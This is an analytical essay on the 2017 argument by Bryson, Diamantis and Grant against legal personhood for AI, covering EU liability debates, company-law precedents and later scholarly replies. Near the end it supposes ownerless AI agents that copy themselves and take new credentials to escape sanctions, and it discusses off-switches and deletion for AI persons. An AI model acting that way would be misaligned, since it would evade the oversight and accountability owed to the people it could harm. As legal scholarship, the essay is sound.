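# Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument against legal personhood for AI

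## The proposal for electronic persons and the meaning of legal personhood

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) argue in *Of, For, and By the People* that a legal system can make an AI system a legal person but should not. They say people would use the new legal person to escape liability, and those it harmed would often have no one to hold to account. A legal person here means any entity, human or not, to which a legal system gives rights or duties, such as a company.

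Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist who had suggested in 2009 that designing human-like AI would be immoral. Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant are legal scholars, and most of the article's evidence comes from company law, arbitration and the law of international organisations. The three write about what they call synthetic persons, purely artificial entities that are not made up of humans. Much of their argument depends on the difference between a company, which has directors and shareholders, and a robot that became a legal person, which might have nobody behind it.

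### What the European Parliament asked for

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were responding to a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. Its members worried that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, depends on finding a human at fault, and that there may be none when a machine has gone on learning after its sale. In paragraph 59 the European Parliament (2017) called on the European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, to study "all possible legal solutions", and listed six. Five concern money and records: compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, limited liability for manufacturers or owners who pay into such a fund, a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth, which proved controversial, was that the law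 might eventually treat the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" that must themselves pay for the harm they do. Parliament added that this status might extend to any robot that makes its own decisions or deals independently with third parties.

The resolution was not binding. Parliament can request legislation, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, as the law firm Dentons pointed out in a note on the resolution. Parliament also said in paragraph 56 that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". In an annex setting out what it wanted in a directive, Parliament asked for insurance and a fund under civil liability but did not include electronic persons.

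Bryson and colleagues correct press reports that the EU had adopted comprehensive rules for robots, and they claim only that Parliament had given the idea of electronic personhood a higher profile than ever before. But they read a little too much into the text. They see openness to the idea in Parliament's calling it "fundamental" to ask whether robots should possess a legal status, but according to their own notes that phrase comes from an earlier wording. The adopted recital raises the milder question of whether the ordinary liability rules are enough.

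### How the proposal ended

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to drop the idea of electronic personhood. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by mid-April, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018). By 8 June there were 257 signatories, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), in which one of them explains the decision to sign. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and attributed it to a view of robots distorted by science fiction.

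According to Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, the signatories ruled out three models for a robot's legal status: the natural person (a human being), the legal entity (such as a company), and the Anglo-Saxon trust, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Under the natural-person model, the robot might acquire human rights, which they thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. This objection is the letter's weak point, because Parliament had suggested an entity that pays for damage, and a legal system can impose a duty to pay without granting human rights. Bryson and colleagues do not use the objection, which would be inconsistent with their account of legal personhood.

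There was also doubt about whether the EU had the power to act. According to the RENFORCE Blog post, Sybe de Vries asked at a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018 whether the EU's competence to harmonise national laws for the internal market extended to an entirely new civil law regime for robots.

The Commission never took the proposal up. Pagallo notes that its AI strategy document of 25 April 2018 does not mention electronic personhood. In 2019, two groups of outside experts that the Commission had set up advised against the idea. One of them, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the summary in ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, one of the group's recommendations is to "refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots".

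The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gave fuller reasoning that November in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It accepted that a legal person could in theory have only duties. But civil liability is a liability to pay, so a legal person with duties and no assets could not compensate a victim. Someone would have to fund the electronic person. The amount would cap what victims could recover, and they would try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine.

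The expert group applied this reasoning to a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. If the car's insurance and assets fall short, injured people have a strong incentive to seek compensation from whoever benefits from the car. If the insurance and assets cover everything that existing rules would have covered, personhood has changed nothing. The argument is good, but it concerns only compensation. The experts expressly took no position on company law, for example on whether an AI system could act as a member of a board.

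On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament reversed its position in a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. It declared legal personhood for AI systems unnecessary because harm is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Even where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, Parliament added, the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

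The EU has not adopted the replacement that Parliament wanted, strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a weaker AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which would have eased the victim's burden of proof, and withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, has no harmonised rules on civil liability. An injured person must therefore rely on national tort law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products without proof of fault, so the original worry that victims might go uncompensated remains. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study that Parliament commissioned, still recommends strict liability for a single responsible operator. One of the study's key findings, in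 the text of the European Parliament (2025), includes the claim that the 2019 experts proposed electronic personhood, which is the reverse of what they wrote.

The idea is also still being discussed after its defeat in Brussels. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thinks it is unclear whether any current AI system is advanced enough to warrant legal personhood. But it expects lawmakers to consider the "perhaps radical" option increasingly if the technology advances fast enough, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports.

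### What a legal person is

Bryson and colleagues take their definition of legal personhood from two sources. Smith wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1928 that "to be a legal person is to be the subject of rights and duties." On this definition, an entity is a legal person to the extent that a legislature or court addresses a right or duty to it, whatever its internal nature. Solaiman's 2017 review of the legal status of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees yields two conditions. A legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights as a legal agent, and it must be subject to the sanctions that the law ordinarily applies to humans.

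The two definitions are not quite congruent, although Bryson, Diamantis and Grant call them so. Read literally, Solaiman's definition excludes rivers and newborn children because neither can know their rights, while Smith's can include both. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant count rivers among their examples, so they are actually working with Smith's definition. But they also need Solaiman's condition about sanctions, which means that a court would have to be able to usefully sanction an electronic person. They find it far from clear that anyone could, or should, build such a thing.

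### Fiction, divisibility and enforcement

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treat legal personhood as a fiction that a legal system grants for its own ends. Corporations are the standard example. A US federal statute defines "person" to include them, and in 1945 the Supreme Court described corporate personality as a fiction "intended to be acted upon as though it were a fact". This fiction has real effects, since a corporation can bind others by contract and must keep its own side of the bargain. Bryson and colleagues compare this with fictionalism in philosophy, the view that people talking about some subject say things that are literally false because it is useful to say them. A philosopher who holds that numbers are a fiction must explain why people use them, for example because they let engineers build aeroplanes, and a lawmaker who creates a legal person must likewise explain why the fiction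 is useful.

The nature of an entity matters little to whether it can be a legal person. A group of states set up the Bank for International Settlements by treaty in 1930 as a company limited by shares. In a later arbitration, one party objected that a body doing partly commercial work could not be a person under international law. The arbitrators ruled that the Bank was an international legal person because states had accepted it as one. The historical survey in *Beyond Personhood*, which runs from Roman law to corporations, trusts and environmental entities, also indicates that legal personhood has served purposes of governance and has not tracked moral agency. Those purposes have not always been decent, since legal systems have also denied personhood to human beings to protect the privileges of a smaller group.

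Legal personhood is also divisible. Children, felons and non-citizens are all legal persons, but their rights and duties differ. US corporations hold nearly every constitutional right, but not the right against self-incrimination at a criminal trial. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody would own it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's best authority is the International Court of Justice. In 1948 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could bring a claim against a state. The Court answered that it could, because the UN is an international person, but that it is not a state and does not have a state's rights and duties. The UN's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions.

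Some judges describe legal personhood as all-or-nothing. In a 2015 case over two captive chimpanzees, a New York trial judge said the law divides the world into persons, who have rights, and things, which have none. That description does not fit well with how courts treat corporations.

If a legislature declared robots legal persons without specifying their rights and duties, it would settle very little, because judges would still have to work out which ones robots had. Bryson and colleagues therefore want the question decided separately for each right and duty. They admit that a full treatment would do this and that theirs does not. Scholars who hold the bundle view (that a legal system can grant these rights and duties singly) could reply that some of them might be safe to grant.

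Having a legal right is different from being able to use it. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to "integral respect". Nature cannot go to court, so this right would be useless if the constitution did not also let anyone in Ecuador sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens did so and stopped the provincial government of Loja from widening a road that was damaging a watershed.

A legal person's duties can also be hard to enforce. The Court had confirmed that the UN could bring claims, but half a century passed before anyone authoritatively affirmed that the UN must answer for its own breaches. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say there is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. They rely heavily on the case of the International Tin Council, which became insolvent and whose creditors found no one they could make pay.

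Unenforceable duties look much harder to fix than unenforceable rights. Ecuador only had to let volunteers sue to enforce nature's rights. To enforce a duty against a robot, there must be a procedure for suing it, someone to answer for it, and money to pay the claimant.

Bryson and colleagues accept that it is "completely possible to declare a machine a legal person". Given their premises, they cannot object that a robot has no mind, since a river can be a legal person without one, or that a robot would have to receive the rights of a human being, since no legal person has to receive any particular right. Even proof that a robot had moral rights would not settle the matter for them, because a legal system would still have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing legal persons. The remaining question is whether legal personhood for robots would do more good than harm to the people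 the legal system exists to protect, by which they mean those it already recognises as people.

That question depends largely on predictions about how people would behave once the new status existed, and whether courts could reach those who hid behind it. Pagallo, who disputes other parts of the article, also treats the legal status of AI systems in civil law as an empirical matter. The premises alone do not favour refusal, since Turner also holds that legal personhood is a fiction and a bundle of rights and obligations, but concludes that granting it to AI could be an elegant answer to the difficulty of assigning responsibility. In Turner's view, it would help to let the AI system hold assets and to have a way of identifying or registering it.

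## The case for refusing AI systems legal personhood

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant begin their case by naming three purposes of a legal system. It should further the material interests of the legal persons it recognises, turn sufficiently weighty moral rights and duties into legal ones, and prefer a human's moral rights when they conflict with the equally weighty moral rights of some other entity. They admit that this last rule is speciesist, but it is mild because it only breaks ties. The law can still protect other things because humans care about them, as some countries protect religious idols.

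They do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. A legal system should grant rights or duties to a new kind of entity only if the grant serves the system's purposes.
2. Morality does not require the grant, because no accepted test shows that robots have moral rights, and people can choose not to build robots that would have them.
3. People would use robots as liability shields, so that a claim for harm stopped at the robot and did not reach them, and courts often could not get past the shield.
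4. Some robots would have no human behind them. When such a robot did harm and ran out of money, its victims would have no remedy and no court could meaningfully punish it.
5. These costs to existing legal persons outweigh the benefits.
6. Therefore a legal system should not make robots legal persons.

The first purpose, furthering the material interests of legal persons, covers whichever legal persons the system recognises. If a legislature made robots legal persons, their material interests would count too. The argument therefore works only if the legislature weighs those interests before making robots legal persons, which is when Bryson, Diamantis and Grant weigh them.

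### The moral step

If robots had moral rights, the second purpose would favour giving them legal rights too. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubt that robots have moral rights. Philosophers disagree about what gives any entity such rights. Some propose consciousness, but scholars use that word for several things, and at worst they define it to include having moral claims, which makes the test circular. Whatever the test, there was no wide agreement in 2017 that any robot consistently passed it.

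Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think public opinion could shift in favor of legal personhood for AI. AI systems were already passing short versions of the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that they were human, and people may come to identify with machines that imitate them well. But developers don't have to build human-like AI. A legislature could ban it, as with human cloning, or restrict it to small-scale individual work and keep it out of commercial products.

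This shows that morality does not require legal personhood for robots at present. The argument is less helpful if someone builds a robot with moral rights anyway. The legal system would then check for conflicts with existing persons' rights, but the tie-breaker in favour of humans applies only where the conflicting rights are equally weighty. On Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's own account, a robot with a strong moral right that conflicted with nobody else's would have a good claim to legal protection.

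### Robots as liability shields

The abuse Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear most is that natural persons will use artificial ones to avoid the consequences of their actions. A firm might give its riskiest work to a robot with little money, and anyone the robot injured could then sue only the robot. The US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* rules out something similar for autonomous weapons by placing the duties of the law of war on the people who use them and never on the weapons.

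The usual legal remedy is veil-piercing, in which a court looks past a legal entity and holds the people behind it liable. Whether a court can do this depends on the law it applies, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant illustrate with two cases.

In the Cayuga arbitration of 1926, the tribunal did look past a legal entity to the people behind it. New York had promised in 1795 to pay the Cayuga Nation, one of the Iroquois peoples, $1,800 a year forever. The Cayugas split at the time of the War of 1812, and from 1811 New York paid only those living in the United States. Great Britain claimed a share for those in Canada. According to the award (United Nations, *Reports of International Arbitral Awards*, 2006), the Nation was a legal unit only under New York law, so on a strict view New York could decide who belonged to it. But the arbitrators' governing treaty required them to apply equity as well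 as international law. They considered the individuals "who were the real beneficiaries" and awarded $100,000.

The case is a weaker precedent than it looks. The arbitrators were looking for the people to whom New York owed money, whereas someone injured by a robot needs to find the people who owe them money. The arbitrators also said they did not need the argument from equity. In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the war, the United States had promised to restore the rights the tribes had in 1811, and the arbitrators held the United States liable on the basis of that promise.

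There was no equity clause in the Tin Council case, and the creditors lost. A group of states had set up the International Tin Council by treaty, and it bought and sold tin to keep the price steady. According to *Conduct Unbecoming*, Mallory's (1990) history of the collapse, the scheme began as a partnership between producing and consuming countries and only later drifted towards a cartel, although Bryson, Diamantis and Grant write that the states aimed to corner the world market. The Council became insolvent in October 1985, owing £900 million to banks and metal brokers. The creditors sued its members, 23 states and the European Economic Community.

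The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected the creditors' claims in 1989. A 1972 statutory order had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", so the judges treated it as a person separate from its members, and in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it. The creditors also argued that international law made the members liable. Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence of such a rule and added that an English court could not have enforced it. Lord Griffiths agreed with regret, because he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He said the solution had to come from diplomacy.

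Bryson, Diamantis and Grant make the outcome sound a little bleaker than it was. They write that nobody could sue the Council in an English court, but one of the creditors before the House of Lords already held a judgment against it, and Mallory reports that creditors had got some cash from it in 1988. They mention a diplomatic solution only as a possibility, but two months after the House of Lords ruled, the creditors who had sued accepted £182.5 million against claims of £513 million. No state admitted liability. The British government put its own share at no more than £31.79 million, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

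The International Tin Council is still Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's best precedent, because lawmakers had given a new kind of entity the power to make contracts without saying who would pay if it could not. Victims of robots might do worse than the Council's creditors, who had chosen to deal with it and could have asked its members for guarantees. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has made no such choice, and is unlikely to have governments negotiating a settlement.

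But Lord Templeman also said that Parliament could have made the members liable for the Council's debts. A legislature that created electronic persons could include such a rule. The case is therefore a good argument against creating a legal person without saying who is liable for its debts, but a much weaker argument against creating one at all.

### How often courts pierce the veil

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant add that courts are cautious about veil-piercing even where the law provides for it. They quote the law and economics scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, who wrote in 1985 that veil-piercing happens "freakishly" and, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

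Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined 1,583 reported American cases from before 1986 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40 per cent of them. The rate hardly changed between the 1960s and the 1980s. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen's *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* combined data from later studies and found lower rates than Thompson's but no significant downward trend.

| Type of case in Thompson's count | Cases | Veil pierced |
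|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,583 | 40% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31% |
| Companies with one individual shareholder | 276 | 50% |
| Claims against a parent company | 386 | 37% |
| Companies with public shareholders | 9 | 0% |

The 40 per cent figure is the success rate among reported attempts to pierce the veil, not a victim's chance of recovering. As Thompson warns, most cases settle, many decisions go unreported, and the disputes that people choose to litigate are not a random sample. Veil-piercing could succeed in 40 per cent of reported attempts and still help few of the people with unpaid claims against companies. It may well be "rare" in that sense, which is the one that matters to victims, but counting court decisions cannot establish or refute this.

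Thompson found that courts pierce the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases, although many commentators had expected them to favor tort victims, who never agreed to deal with the company. Part of the reason is that many contract cases involve misrepresentation, where courts nearly always pierce the veil, but the gap remains when those cases are left out. This supports Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, because most people injured by robots would bring tort claims.

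A robot with a single human owner might resemble a one-shareholder company, where courts pierced the corporate veil in half of the reported cases. If a large company made each of its robots a legal person, the closest comparison would be a parent company with many subsidiaries, where the rate was 37 per cent. Owners would still benefit from liability protection that held in at least half of the reported cases.

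Calling veil piercing "unprincipled" now looks too strong. In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined more than 300 decisions to see whether the court could rationally have found that the owners deceived creditors or siphoned assets out of the company. In about three-quarters of them, it could. This test is lenient, since the judge may not have relied on the good reason that was available. But the result suggests that an owner who emptied a robot's account to defeat a claim would run a real risk of personal liability.

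None of this evidence distinguishes robots from companies. Anyone who wants a liability shield can already form a company, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think companies needed legal personhood to drive economic progress as they have. They must therefore show that legal personhood would be worse for robots than for companies, and they rely mostly on the case of a robot with no human behind it.

### Robots with nobody behind them

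A company has people behind it, so a court that pierces the veil will find someone there. An advanced robot might have no human directing it after its creation, and veil-piercing would then be little use. Such a robot could enforce its rights against humans, while humans could not enforce theirs against the robot. (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant write at one point that "only the former would be answerable to the latter", which taken literally means the reverse, but their argument is clear from the rest of the passage.)

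Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that this might not matter if there were a working procedure for suing the robot and the robot could pay, but they see difficulties with both. The people who make up a company can handle a lawsuit for it, but it is unclear who would appear for a robot. The robot might represent itself, though the problem could arise well before any AI system is good enough to argue in court. It might hire a lawyer, but then it would need money. The law could require a robot's creators to put funds in an account, but once those funds ran out the robot would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court ordered. A human with no money can still apologise or go to prison, but they think such sanctions are unavailable for robots or would achieve nothing.

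Nor would careful design remove the problem, since anything that acts in society will sometimes cause harm by accident.

This part of the argument is weak where it moves from "nobody directs the robot" to "nobody is answerable for it". Nobody directs a dog when it bites, but the victim can sue the owner, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant themselves point out. A robot would leave its victims with nobody to sue only if it had no owner, or if the law that made it a legal person also released its owner from liability. They call the electronic person a possible "legal black hole" that absorbs a human's responsibilities, but they assume that the owner would be released and do not argue for it. The assumption is partly excusable because the European Parliament's wording made the robot itself responsible for the damage.

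Bryson, Diamantis and Grant end with three ways a new legal person can fail. It can be accountable but have no money, like the Tin Council, so a claimant who wins collects nothing. It can be fully financed but unaccountable, like the UN. Or it can be one of a kind, like the Bank for International Settlements, so nobody knows in advance which rules apply to it.

The Bank for International Settlements is the mildest of these warnings. Some of its founders doubted that its international status was tenable, so they also gave it a status in Swiss law, but excluded Swiss law for its most important purposes. More than seventy years later, claimants took the Bank to arbitration, which had to settle its legal status. Because they were able to bring a case, the unclear status caused expense and confusion rather than impunity. With robots, this trouble would probably fade as courts decided more cases,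 but robots without the money to pay claims would remain a harder problem.

### From a warning to "never"

Premise 5 has the least support. In their abstract, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant compare the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account with the "highly precarious" moral interests that legal personhood might protect. They do not estimate the economic benefits, saying only that the idea may have economic appeal, as do many hazards the law protects people from. They grant that the benefits could in theory outweigh the drawbacks, and that very careful planning might produce ways of holding robots to account. Yet in their last sentence they call for ensuring that purely synthetic intelligent entities "never become persons, either in law or fact".

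Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's warning about likely harms does not justify refusing AI systems legal personhood permanently. It might if they had examined every right and duty and shown that each would do more harm than good whatever robots became, but they say they have not done this. A principle that only humans and bodies made up of humans may be legal persons would also justify a permanent refusal, and the article's title, which comes from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, hints at such a principle. But they accept rivers as legal persons, which is inconsistent with that principle.

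The remaining argument is that a legislature might sensibly rule out legal personhood for AI systems as a precaution, even when the costs and benefits look close, if a mistaken grant would be very hard to undo. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant do not argue that it would be. Without that premise, their evidence supports refusing personhood only until someone shows how to hold AI systems to account.

The words "in fact" are easier to defend. They amount to a demand that nobody build robots with moral rights. If developers complied, refusing robots legal personhood would not wrong any robot.

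### Bryson's later versions

Bryson has since put the case more strongly. When a reader asked what safeguards would keep synthetic persons accountable, Bryson replied in a July 2018 blog post that there is no way to make an AI system itself accountable. Bryson presented this as the point of the 2017 article, although the article had left open that careful planning might find a way.

In September 2018, Bryson's *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* set out reasons for refusing AI systems legal personhood. Law works mainly by deterring people from doing wrong, and compensating victims is secondary. Prison and fines deter humans because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and loss of power. A programmer can easily make a program output "Don't put me in jail!" but cannot easily give a machine that aversion. Bryson imagines fitting a robot with a bomb that explodes once it has been alone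 for five minutes. The bomb would do the robot far more damage than ten minutes of loneliness does a human, but it would not necessarily motivate the robot. If a smartphone had the same device, neither its address book nor its alarm clock would care. Bryson also asks, if someone could build a machine that suffered, what right anyone would have to make it for sale.

This argument concerns only deterrence, and a fund could compensate victims even if paying caused the robot no suffering. A penalty deters if it changes behaviour, and Bryson does not show that this requires suffering. The smartphone example suits the argument because a smartphone's parts are separate, but a smartphone is less like an AI agent in which a single trained model both makes the plans and carries them out.

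Bryson would instead place responsibility on whoever chooses to let an AI system operate autonomously. She would also require secure records of how developers built and trained the system, and logs of its decisions. The same report partly explains why robots might be worse legal persons than companies. Legal personhood works for companies only to the extent that the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong, and shell companies already let those people avoid the consequences. A new status for AI would reward firms for automating whole business processes, because they could cap their legal and tax liabilities at the cost of setting up an artificial person. Bryson concludes that the probable harm would "far, far outweigh" any benefit, but gives no estimate of either.

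Bryson made the strongest version of the case in a May 2026 post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She wrote that it is impossible to build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that making any artefact a legal person would therefore break justice and democracy. Such an impossibility might justify never granting AI systems legal personhood, because no future design could change the answer. But the post is a short reply to a correspondent, and in it Bryson asserts the impossibility without arguing for it. Her inference also fits badly with the 2017 article. A river is not a human's peer either, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant did not think this prevented a legislature from making it a legal person.

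Bryson also argues, independently of the claim about peers, that anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would become "a vector of power for capital" if it could bear responsibility. (The largest AI models are harder to copy, and Bryson counts those as corporate infrastructure.) Easy copying makes the liability shield more worrying, because a firm that could create legal persons as easily as it copies software could spread its risks among as many of them as it liked, each with almost no money.

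## How other scholars have answered the argument

Joshua Jowitt and Jacob Turner both answer Bryson, Diamantis and Grant by name. Jowitt challenges the second premise, that morality does not require granting AI systems legal personhood, and Turner challenges the third, about liability shields. Later writers mostly make their own arguments for or against legal personhood for AI systems, but these bear on the same premises. Some of them agree with the article's conclusion for different reasons.

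### Rights that costs cannot outweigh

Jowitt (2020), in *Assessing Contemporary Legislative Proposals for their compatibility with a natural law case*, builds on Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher who tried to derive rights from the mere fact that people act for purposes. Gewirth's derivation goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose treats that purpose as good.
2. Nobody can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
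3. An agent that regards them as necessary must hold that others ought not to take them away, and so must claim a right to them.
4. The agent's only ground for this claim is that it is an agent. It must therefore accept the same claim from every other agent or contradict itself.

Jowitt then applies the result to AI:

5. Step 4 does not mention being human, so it covers any AI system that is an agent.
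6. If a legal system enforces rights only for legal persons, it must make such an AI system a legal person.
7. A rule that excluded the AI system would not be a valid legal norm.

The last step makes this a natural law argument, since natural lawyers hold that whether a rule is law depends partly on morality. Jowitt has in mind "noumenal" agency, using Kant's word for things as they are in themselves rather than as they appear. To count as an agent, an AI system would have to actually make choices, not just behave as if it did. Jowitt treats agency as sufficient but not necessary for legal personhood, so companies can be legal persons without being agents in this sense.

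If this argument works, a legislature would have to make the AI system a legal person even if Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were right about every abuse they predict in their 2017 article, just as it cannot refuse a human being that status because the human might run up debts. Their own definition also makes step 6 hard to reject. If an entity is a legal person whenever the law addresses a right to it, no legal system can enforce an AI system's rights without making it a legal person to that extent.

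Bryson, Diamantis and Grant could dispute steps 3 and 7. Against step 3, critics of Gewirth have long objected that an agent can need its freedom, and fight for it, without believing that anyone owes it anything. Against step 7, judges applied and officials enforced the rules of legal systems that permitted slavery, and it seems more natural to call those rules wicked laws than to deny that they were laws. But rejecting step 7 would do little to help Bryson and colleagues, because they agree that a legal system should turn sufficiently weighty moral rights into legal ones.

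Their best answer is probably that nobody can observe noumenal agency, so no test could show that an AI system had it. No test could show it in humans either, and people do not ask each other for proof. But a legislature has much better reason to assume that other humans are agents than to assume it of a machine that developers trained to imitate them. This answer justifies delaying legal personhood for AI systems, but not ruling it out forever.

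In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings, who exist anyway and are only recognised by the law. This distinction plays little part in the 2017 article. Alexander, Simon and Pinard share Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's worry about giving AI systems fictional personhood, but they think some future systems may merit non-fictional personhood.

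Their reason is that a legal system's rules should make sense together. People may want to marry their companion robots, leave them an inheritance or emancipate them, and nobody can do any of these with an object. If judges made exceptions one at a time, the law would become convoluted and differ from country to country.

Bryson and colleagues could answer that a legislature can refuse to let people marry robots. A legal system that treated every AI system as an object would be consistent. It would be mistaken only if some AI systems really were persons, so the appeal to coherence depends on the moral question of whether any are.

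Alexander and colleagues also describe the river cases in a way that would help Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. They argue that the legal person is always an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, never the river itself. Bryson and colleagues accepted rivers as legal persons, and so gave up the principle that only humans and bodies made up of humans can qualify. If Alexander and colleagues are right, Bryson and colleagues could have kept that principle, and it would give them a principled reason to refuse AI systems fictional personhood, though not the other kind.

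In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that humans could still stop a non-fictional AI person if it became dangerous. They think the principles that US law uses to balance rights and guarantee due process would let a legislature require an off-switch that suspends the system and stores its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They also suggest that an advanced system with rights might cooperate more readily than one that humans could delete at will.

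Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify for natural personhood, and they do not recommend building systems that would. They offer their proposal as a fallback in case a ban on such systems fails. Bryson also wants nobody to build such systems, so their position is closer to Bryson's than one might expect from the word "rights", although the 2017 article offers no fallback.

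### Someone to sue

Turner accepts the first premise and thinks legal personhood could help when responsibility is hard to assign. If several people wrote an AI system's code, a victim may not know whom to sue, but the victim could identify and sue a registered AI system with its own assets.

Turner responds to the concern about liability shields by citing cases from company law, where the same danger exists. In one, *Petrodel v Prest* (2013), Lord Sumption conceded in the UK Supreme Court that a company's separate personality is in a sense a fiction, but called it "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". This implies that lawyers do not abandon a useful fiction just because some people abuse it.

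Bryson and colleagues could use the same judgment against Turner. Lord Sumption limited veil-piercing to cases where people use a company to evade a liability they already have. A firm that registers a delivery robot as a legal person before the robot has injured anyone has no liability to evade yet, so an English court would probably not pierce the veil.

Turner's notes also mention the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that in some US states people can already give an AI system legal personhood in practice, through a limited liability company with no members. If Bayern is right, a legislature can't prevent AI systems from gaining legal personhood merely by declining to create electronic persons. Thomas Grant, who co-wrote the 2017 article, also wrote a paper with Bayern and others that year on company law and autonomous systems.

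Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, take the case for accountability further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They cite other work by Bryson but not the 2017 article. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared legal persons with no human who could be held responsible for them, but Leibo and colleagues expect AI agents of this kind to exist whether or not any legislature makes them legal persons.

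Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The agent need not be a criminal's tool. For instance, people might have come to trust it to settle a certain kind of dispute and kept using it after the owner's death. Circumstances could then change until something that used to be harmless became harmful.

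Leibo and colleagues compare this agent to a ship. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owners do not appear and pay, sell it or its cargo to satisfy the judgment, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

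Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler rule, which would require every AI agent to have a human or company as its sponsor, but they reject it as insufficient. A sponsor might escape liability by arguing that it neither controlled the agent's decision nor could have foreseen it. The rule also fails altogether if the sponsor has died or cannot be found, which Leibo and colleagues expect to be common.

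A legislature can answer the objection about control fairly easily by abolishing the defence that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that since January 2026 California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising this defence. An AI agent that counts as property would also still have an owner after its original owner died, because property normally passes to heirs or to the state. The problem of a hidden owner is harder to solve than either of these.

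The ship analogy also doesn't show that the agent must be a legal person. Alexander and colleagues point out that a suit against a thing gives the thing no legal standing. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court was deciding who should have the wine, and it did not hold the casks responsible for anything. Such suits exist to bind people who are absent or unknown. Police can also seize software that is not a legal person. Swiss authorities did this in 2015 with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that Turner discusses, in which a program bought random goods, including ecstasy, on an online black market.

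Even with legal personhood, arresting an AI agent would do less for its victims than arresting a ship. A court can sell a ship for a lot of money, but a program that anyone can copy might fetch nothing, and the agent may already have spent its funds. Seizure would stop the agent, which is worth doing, but it would not compensate anyone. Bryson and colleagues' objection about empty legal persons therefore still stands on compensation.

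Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer. They would require AI agents to register capital or insurance, and they compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. A court could also revoke an agent's registration and with it the right to do business. But an agent might copy itself and acquire new credentials, like a company that shuts down to escape its debts and reopens under another name. To prevent this, they want records of which agent created which, and they want the companies that supply the underlying models to refuse service to agents under sanction.

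These measures would work best on agents whose owners are willing to register them. Someone who wanted to stay hidden could run a model with publicly available weights, so no supplier could refuse them. Capital requirements also bring back the cap on compensation that worried the EU's experts in 2019.

Leibo and colleagues make a stronger case on punishment. They cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI system with property has something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it. If so, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were too quick to assume that sanctions would achieve nothing. Leibo and colleagues are also right that refusing legal personhood does not compensate the victims of an ownerless agent. The best reply is that rights to own property and make contracts would help such an agent keep operating and would encourage people to create more of them.

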